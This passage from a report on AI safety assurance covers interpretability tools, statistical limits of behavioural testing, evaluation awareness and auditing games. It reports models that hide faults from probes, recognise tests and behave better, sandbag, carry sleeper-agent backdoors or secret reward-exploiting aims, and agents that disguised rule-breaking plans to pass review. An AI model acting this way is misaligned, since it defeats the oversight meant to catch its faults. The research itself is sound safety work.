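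The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features at the other end of the ranking, which had become weaker after the bad training. Strengthening some of them again also made the misaligned models behave well. But when the researchers weakened these features in the original model, many caused only limited misalignment. Monitoring only the toxic persona would therefore miss some of what had changed, and weakening a feature may not be enough to cause a fault that strengthening it can help repair.

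Wang and colleagues also found a simpler repair that required no knowledge of the toxic persona feature. They fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 examples of good behaviour. The feature was more valuable as a warning. Researchers could use it to distinguish the misaligned models from the others, and sometimes to predict that a training run would cause misalignment before the model's sampled answers showed any. This is a modest success at finding a fault early, though the researchers had discovered the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned.

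### Choosing what a model learns

If an internal signal can reveal that training is going wrong, developers could use it to change the training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes doing this for every training example.

Goodfire gives the example of a maths solution written in the style of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire splits each proposed change to the model into contributions from sparse autoencoder features, some related to arithmetic and others to pirates. A developer could then keep the arithmetic contributions and discard the rest. With the same approach, a developer might find that examples of insecure code were strengthening a villainous character in the model, and prevent this.

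Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate direction from each update does not stop the model from learning to talk like a pirate. The examples still reward pirate talk, so the model learns another way to produce it. Many researchers fear that the same thing will happen whenever developers train a model against an internal measurement.

Training a model to lower a probe's readings can stop the probe from detecting a fault without removing the fault. Suppose that a model lies when the sum of two activations is above 1, and that a probe for lying measures only the first. At (2, 0), the model lies and the probe detects it. If the developers then penalise high readings on the probe, training could reduce both activations to zero, which would make the model honest. It could also move them to (0, 2), where the model still lies but the probe reads zero. If lying helps the model to earn rewards elsewhere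 in training, the second change earns more reward.

Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the idea go wrong in this way. In its work on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), it runs the probe on a copy of the model whose weights never change. The copy processes the answers that the trained model writes, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The trained model can therefore change its reward only by changing its answers, not by rearranging its own activations.

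Goodfire says the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the company itself and covers only one kind of fault. Training could also still favour false statements that the frozen copy fails to recognise.

Training on interpretability tools, even if it worked, would make them less useful as an independent test of the finished model, which is how Amodei wants to use them. Goodfire suggests using different tools for training and testing. Sparse autoencoders need little enough compute to run throughout training, while slower methods such as activation verbalisers could check the result. But Goodfire admits that its most successful tools share assumptions about how networks store information, so training that hides something from one of them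 might hide it from others. It describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical for now.

### Automated researchers and ten known faults

Developers can also train against a model's outputs without intervening directly on its internals. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much of this work AI agents can do. They assigned agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

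Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the others. It could not see the test questions, and the rules barred it from copying the behaviour of a stronger model. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

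$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents' target was the geometric mean of this progress over three to five tests, so a method that stopped two kinds of jailbreak but made no progress on a third scored zero.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved on the original model in a test the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Having several tests was important, because methods the agents developed against a single test didn't generalise.

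Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison isn't fair, as Chen and colleagues say. The researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores.

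Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few it disguised a rule-breaking plan to get it past review. None of the methods that the study reports as successes came from cheating. The reviewer that confirmed the cases was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have overlooked the same tricks that the agents did. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

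In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best set of around 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this same audit, which covered only the ten faults, so the result doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

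Most of the agents' methods relied on sorting the small models' own answers by simple rules and did not use interpretability. For jailbreaks, however, the agents raised their score by combining ordinary safety training with edits to the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that largely controls whether a model refuses a request. Andy Arditi and colleagues identified this direction in 2024 through interpretability research.

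Side effects got less attention than the faults. The study checked general ability with tests of knowledge, school maths and instruction-following, and rejected a method only if the decline was statistically clear. A method could therefore pass despite a small decline, or a large one in an untested ability. The trial on Opus 4.8 also rejected methods that made any of the ten faults significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware of being tested.

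This approach depends on a test for each fault. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first danger in automating the work, because the agents have no score to improve without a test.

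## What behavioural testing can establish

Developers can miss a fault that rarely appears, even when they know to test for it. How rare a fault they can detect depends on how many tests they run, and a short calculation gives the limit.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of requests, and testers pick $n$ requests at random from the kind it will get in use. The model passes each test with probability $1-p$, so it passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

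$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that failed more than $3/n$ of the time would pass all $n$ tests less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call $3/n$ a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The true rate could be anywhere below that limit, including zero. The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded up.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need to run 300 million tests without a failure.

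Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

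Testers might also try to predict a program's reliability from how much it improves as they repair its faults. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

A good track record adds less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing. The observer should then give it only a 50% chance of running for the same time again. They applied similar reasoning to a developer's past products. If all $n$ of them met the required standard, the next one will meet it with probability

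$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even this estimate assumes the new product is like the old ones, which is doubtful for AI companies because their new models are often meant to do things the old ones couldn't.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international industry standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

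Language models are easier to test than aircraft software in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. In the example above, 300 million tests would take only as much computing as three days of ordinary use. But a person or a program has to judge each answer. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, 300 million tests will produce about 300,000 false alarms. A grader that overlooks some bad answers is worse, because the results can then show no failures when there were some.

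### When the tests don't match the use

The $3/n$ limit applies only to failures that the tests count, on requests like those in the tests. Both limitations caused problems for OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

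The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and most of the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results and user data and released it. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

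More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because this failure wasn't rare. The requests in the user trial were realistic, but the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI admits that it hadn't fully recognised how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where sycophancy can do the most harm.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI have since tried to make testing more like real use. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers compared the predicted rates with the rates after release.

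The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, on kinds of misbehaviour that both could measure and whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for the difficult prompts. But the simulation's estimates of the actual rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the rates hadn't changed since the previous model.

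The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they may be able to fix. More encouragingly, an automatic audit of the simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of the first model that did it, though the researchers only ran that audit afterwards.

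Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Independent testers could therefore learn something useful from old public conversations, at least about ordinary chat.

### Failures too rare to sample

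Tests that use realistic requests can still miss rare failures. As Williams and colleagues point out, a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Testers can therefore learn more from each question by asking it many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. The single answer that Llama 3.1 8B favoured was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request from the same model, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

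Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures that have not yet happened. They measure how likely each test question is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it never does so during testing, and look at how the risk from the worst question grows as they add more questions. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of the bad behaviour on a question so risky that only one in $n$ is as bad. Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows

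$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest questions in the test.

As an invented example, take $C = 48$ and $k = 0.301$, which halves the left side each time $n$ grows tenfold:

| Riskiest question among | $-\ln Q$ | Chance of bad behaviour on that question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
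| 100,000 | 1.5 | 22% |

A tester who asked 1,000 questions once each would probably see nothing wrong. But the trend in the first two rows would still indicate that at least one of the next 100,000 questions could be dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested risk forecasts on Claude models, mostly with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were within that range. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate could persuade a company to release an unsafe model.

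In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also gave accurate forecasts. The researchers did not test what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions.

The method also assumes that risk rises smoothly from ordinary questions to the worst ones. Littlewood and Strigini warned against such assumptions for conventional software, which tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events. Extrapolation suits language models better, because the probability of a failure can rise gradually before the failure becomes common. But if a fault depends on one unusual trigger, questions without the trigger may give no sign of it, and the extrapolated risk will look low.

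If testers already know which question worries them, they can measure a tiny probability with far fewer samples. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They use a steering vector to make a version of the model that misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and correct for the difference. If $P(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $x$ and $S(x)$ is the probability that the steered one does, the estimate from $m$ answers is

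$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{P(x_i)}{S(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose there is only one harmful answer, which the original model gives once in 10,000 tries and the steered version gives half the time. With 500 samples from the original, testers have a 95% chance of never seeing it. With 500 from the steered version, they see it about 250 times. They weight each occurrence by the answer's probability in the original model divided by its probability in the steered version, which is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. Their estimate of the original model's rate is therefore 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

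The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The researchers steered the model with the direction that controls refusal, which shows that knowledge of a model's insides can improve a behavioural test. But the steered model has to produce the same kinds of harm as the original, or the estimate may come out too low. The estimate also applies to only one exact wording, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rephrasing could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

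Their models were small. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates rare failures in two frontier models as well as ten open ones, but the failure is an answer that uses excessive computing resources, which is much easier to measure than deception.

### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make this assumption false. The model might then behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that nothing in the test is real.

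Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 can detect that it is being tested. They gave separate copies of the model the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether the record came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and for reasoning about how the model is being overseen, which they call metagaming.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
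|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classified the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model wrote that its alignment was being tested | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasoned about its oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The copies mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Simulated conversations did much better than traditional tests, and all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real use.

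Other models can also tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify records as one or the other. It scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

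The results depend partly on the method. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions that worked well on one model could work little better than chance on another. The results also depended on which model had written the real conversations, because every model that judged them rated conversations with Claude as less like tests.

How often models mention being tested varies widely. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of runs in its tests for scheming, and Anthropic saw the rate in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers that six open models gave to prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. But a model's not mentioning a test is weak evidence that it is unaware of being tested, since descriptions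 of Claude Opus 4.6's activations indicated awareness on several tests where the model never mentioned it.

The $3/n$ limit could be far too low if a model can recognise tests. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 98.9% of them, then only 110 of 10,000 tests without a failure would be evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 2.7%, or from 30,000 failures a day to 2.7 million.

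That is close to a worst case, because a model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted, and may not change its behaviour if it does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two results that support this distinction. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that voicing awareness had limited effect on models' behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found that only five of 25 models showed a gap above 1% between how readily they complied with requests when they seemed to be observed and when they did not. However, Williams and colleagues' graders judged that thoughts about being tested influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

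Researchers can test directly whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. They use a steering vector to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, then run the same test again. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic and two other groups changed models' safety-related behaviour this way. When Anthropic did it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, bad behaviour became more common in some tests, which suggests that some of the model's good results depended on recognising the test.

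The size of the change is harder to interpret. Any push on a model's activations can disturb its behaviour, so researchers need to compare the result with the effects of similarly strong pushes in unrelated directions. If nothing changes, they may have suppressed only part of the representation. Still, the experiment can help answer a question that more tests can't, because a model that recognises the first 10,000 tests as tests will probably recognise the next 10,000 too.

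### Proving instead of sampling

Samplers have to find a failure, or something close to it, before they can count it. Knowing how a network works could remove that requirement. The neuron at the start of this report multiplies its inputs by 0.5 and −0.8 and adds 0.1. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the sum can't exceed 0.6, which it reaches when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The arithmetic establishes this limit for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

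In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove such limits for whole networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP, to output the largest number in a short list. There are $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so a computer can prove how accurate a network is on them by checking every one.

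Checking every input is hopeless for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts of only ten pieces. A useful proof has to be compact, meaning that it takes much less computation than checking every input, so it has to exploit the way the network works.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave a tighter limit on the error. Writing such proofs is a strict test of an explanation, because someone who misunderstands the network cannot prove much about it.

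The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that no explanation accounted for. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each of which can shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and typically total about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the shifts go the same way and total 10. With more layers, these allowances quickly compound until the proof guarantees nothing.

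The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, looks for good estimates instead of proofs. In 2024, its researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often a model would output a particular word-piece that might appear less than once in 100,000 prompts. One of their methods splits each final activation into two parts that it treats as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand prompts give a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare word-piece even if none of the thousand prompts did. If the parts aren't independent, some of those combinations could never occur, and the estimate will be wrong.

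Wu and Hilton tested their methods on models of one, two and four layers, and checked the estimates against billions of samples. All the methods outperformed ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, did better than recombining activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the recombination method as a baseline for estimates in trained transformers. It notes that another approach has mathematical guarantees, but only for MLPs with random weights.

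Four layers is far fewer than the 64 in Qwen3-32B, and the largest models have trillions of parameters. Wu and Hilton's task, estimating the probability of one word-piece on artificial sets of prompts, was also simpler than anything safety requires. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took many steps over several days and influenced one another, so a comparable estimate for them would also need a model of their surroundings.

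Littlewood and Strigini noted another difficulty besides size. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match the real ones. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems. Finding the largest of four numbers is such a problem, because everyone agrees on the right answer. But a manipulative answer has no formal definition, so a proof that a model never gives one would be only as good as the judgement of the grader it relied on.

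## Whether inspection and testing together find hidden faults

Nobody can prove that a large language model is free of hidden faults, so an audit of a commercial model has no known right answer. To get one, researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether other people find it. They call this an auditing game.

### Four teams and a secret objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They gave a language model the secret aim of exploiting errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors. One supposed error was that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong there. They then trained the model to exploit most of these errors and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited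 errors it had only read about, so it had learned the general aim as well as the particular tricks.

Four teams looked for a model's secret aim without knowing what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tricks to make the model reveal its aim, and searches of the training data.

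The result doesn't show that the winners succeeded because they looked inside the model. They also had the training data, which included documents that described the reward models' errors in plain English. A developer whose model picked up a bad aim by accident would have no such documents to find.

Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a second game in 2025, using models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors who saw only the outputs couldn't reliably identify these models. Games like these are rare because they need teams of experts, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer.

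### Automated auditors

AI agents can play auditing games as often as researchers like. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used such agents in *AuditBench* to audit versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted faults, such as constant flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, or a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each fault in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the fault. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all.

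The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After investigating a model, it made ten guesses about the fault, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. When it could only talk to the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues then gave the auditor one of five internal tools: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle, or one of two kinds of steering vector. On average, these tools helped with only one of the four groups of models:

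| Training that planted the fault | Training against confession | Success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of concealment | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Examples of concealment | Roughly unchanged, at about 34% |
| Documents | Examples plus penalties for confessing | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Examples plus penalties for confessing | Down 3.8 points |

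A tool can do harm by wasting the auditor's time. One steering vector pushed models towards honesty, but the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

The best tools worked from outside the audited model. In the most successful one, a second model wrote the openings of many texts, and the audited model continued them without the usual chat format. This raised the auditor's overall success rate to 58.0%. The tool worked best on models that had learned their faults from documents, reaching 86.6% in the group trained less strongly against confessing. Continuing a document resembles those models' training, so some of this success probably depends on how the researchers planted the faults.

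Sheshadri and colleagues also found that auditors often failed to use good evidence, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. More capable agents may make better use of such hints.

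The scoring overstates how useful the auditor would be in practice, because nobody would know which of its ten guesses was right. Suppose an auditor finds a particular fault in one run out of 16. If the runs are independent, ten runs have a 48% chance of finding it at least once, but they also produce up to 100 guesses to check.

*AuditBench* gave its auditor each tool as an extra, but a real auditor who spends time on one method has less time for others. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which tests auditors on medical models with planted biases, accounts for this by making each internal reading use up two of the auditor's 15 turns.

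### Why planted faults can stand out

Training a model on one narrow subject tends to change a small set of its internal representations, often in ways that people can interpret. An auditor can then look for concepts unrelated to the text the model is reading. If a model whose secret word is "gold" represents gold while it reads a question about the weather, the concept must come from the model's training, because the question doesn't mention gold.

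Some planted faults are much easier to detect from a model's internals than from its outputs. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted weaknesses when it gave 2024. A tester who never tried 2024 would see nothing wrong. Barez and colleagues report that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues later detected the bad behaviour from the model's activations. But this works only when the trigger is in the prompt, so such a probe is better suited to flagging bad behaviour during use than to finding the fault beforehand.

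Most natural faults don't introduce a concept that is missing from the text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function for picking random numbers, and the names of the function's two inputs misled it. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

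Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools for inspecting a model's internals help to predict such effects. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the chance that an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In some trials it could also consult activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None improved its predictions for either of the two main models. Replacing Opus with a model from OpenAI or Google gave the same result. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

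The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions made the connection explicit in only 0.6% of cases. In the random-number example, a reading that mentions "max", "min" and a range of numbers gives no new information to an agent that can already see the program.

The agents in the study could read activations but not change them, because steering or patching would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The results are therefore not evidence against steering or patching. The agents also had to judge a cause that someone else had proposed, whereas the auditor in *AuditBench* had to form its own hypothesis about the fault.

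Some researchers argue that internal tools are better at suggesting causes than at confirming them. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause. In one case, Claude answered English prompts in Russian because of faulty training examples. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The autoencoder may still have saved time, but these cases don't show that researchers needed it to think of the causes.

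Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to hide their faults, whereas GPT-4o's sycophancy, which nobody had trained it to hide, was clear within days of the April 2025 update that caused it. None of these experiments covers what might be the hardest fault to find, one that develops gradually during ordinary training, leaves no out-of-place concept behind, and comes with a tendency to conceal it.

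### What inspection has added before release

Developers release many new models with a system card, which describes how they tested the model. Anthropic included interpretability work in its cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic used interpretability tools on questions whose answers nobody could check any other way, such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it, reasoned about its grader, or had negative emotions that it didn't express. Most of the examples came with warnings about how far to trust them.

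Inspection contributed most clearly when Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested, and bad behaviour became more common in some tests. But Anthropic already had reason to suspect that recognising tests was improving the results, because the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested, and measuring the effect still required a behavioural test. The experiment is good evidence for using inspection and testing together, but inspection did not discover a fault that nobody suspected.

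Some faults get past all the checks a developer makes before using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's early internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Neither those tests nor any inspection OpenAI had done kept the model from going into use. The company turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

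### Useful tools or complete explanations

Neel Nanda's group at Google DeepMind favours pragmatic interpretability, which judges a method by how much it helps with a measurable task. Nanda doubts that interpretability alone can give high reliability and would use it as one safeguard among several.

The pragmatic approach has produced some of the field's most usable results. Ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoders, which take much more compute to train. Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 needed a direction that changed how the model responded to tests, but it didn't need a full explanation of how the model recognised them.

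Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained networks with very few connections, defends the more ambitious aim of fully explaining how a network works. He argues that methods not based on full understanding may stop working when models or conditions change, whereas knowledge of the mechanism should still apply. His best evidence is a bracket-counting circuit that his team understood well enough to predict a failure on long lists before seeing one.

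*AuditBench* also gives some support to Gao's worry, because it shows that a team can improve its score on a measurable task and still fail at the job the task was meant to represent. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using quick tests that checked whether a tool's output contained useful information about a fault. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the audit, and gains on the easiest models disappeared on the hardest ones.

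The pragmatists can reply that nobody has a complete explanation of any commercial model, and that even small networks are hard to explain fully. Barez and colleagues cite networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations of a shape. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of how these networks worked. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team found gaps in both. This looks like ordinary scientific progress, but a developer who relied on the first explanation would have had an incomplete account of the network.

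For a model due for release this year, developers can use only the partial tools that already exist. But researchers in the pragmatic programme need known faults to measure their progress, so they may end up with tools that find only faults like those they practised on. Gao's programme might eventually avoid this problem, but only if its explanations become much more complete and much easier to produce.

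### How partial coverage creates false confidence

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that understanding how models work can help make them safer, especially by diagnosing failures that tests miss, but that it should be one of several layers of protection. For auditing models before release, they recommend behavioural tests, probes and automated auditors. They leave out circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, though they consider both promising for monitoring models in use.

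The danger that worries them most is false confidence. Suppose a team examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception. The circuit could still be in the other 70%. To see how little the search should reassure anyone, suppose they had thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of such a circuit, and that it was equally likely to be anywhere. After the search, the chance is

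$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 7.2\%$$

Even this small improvement depends on the team recognising the circuit if they saw it. Barez and colleagues give several reasons why the team might not. Features with harmless labels can contribute to deception. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce a model's activations accurately without capturing how the model computes them. A circuit that explains every test example may have a backup that takes over in other cases. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state exactly what they examined, for example by saying that they found no deception circuit among the components with the highest 10% of attribution scores.

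How much adding behavioural tests helps depends on whether the two methods miss the same faults. Suppose the tests would reveal this deception half the time. If the two methods miss it independently, both miss it 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5), and two clean results reduce the chance of a deception circuit to about 3.7%. But if inspection finds only what the tests would have found, the chance is 5.3%, the same as with the tests alone.

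*AuditBench* gives some evidence of this overlap. On one model with a planted bias against AI regulation, the auditor found the bias in one of 16 runs when it could only talk to the model, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But with each of two methods that worked from outside the model, it found the bias in 15. Other models were trained to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. None of the internal tools helped the auditor find this fault, but with a method that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it found the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

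Combining two outside methods can help in the same way. When the auditor had summaries from Petri, an automated tool that puts models through long and difficult conversations, it found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it found a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, partly because it asked fewer questions of its own. A developer would therefore do better to run separate audits with and without the summaries than to give every auditor all the tools.

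Inspection tools can also stop working without anybody noticing. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector that no longer has an effect produces no error message, and that a monitor based on a few features may miss the same danger when it is expressed in unfamiliar language. Publishing a model's safety mechanisms can help attackers avoid them, but it also lets other researchers check the work. Barez and colleagues recommend testing safeguards against attackers who know exactly how they work.

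### Putting the evidence into one argument

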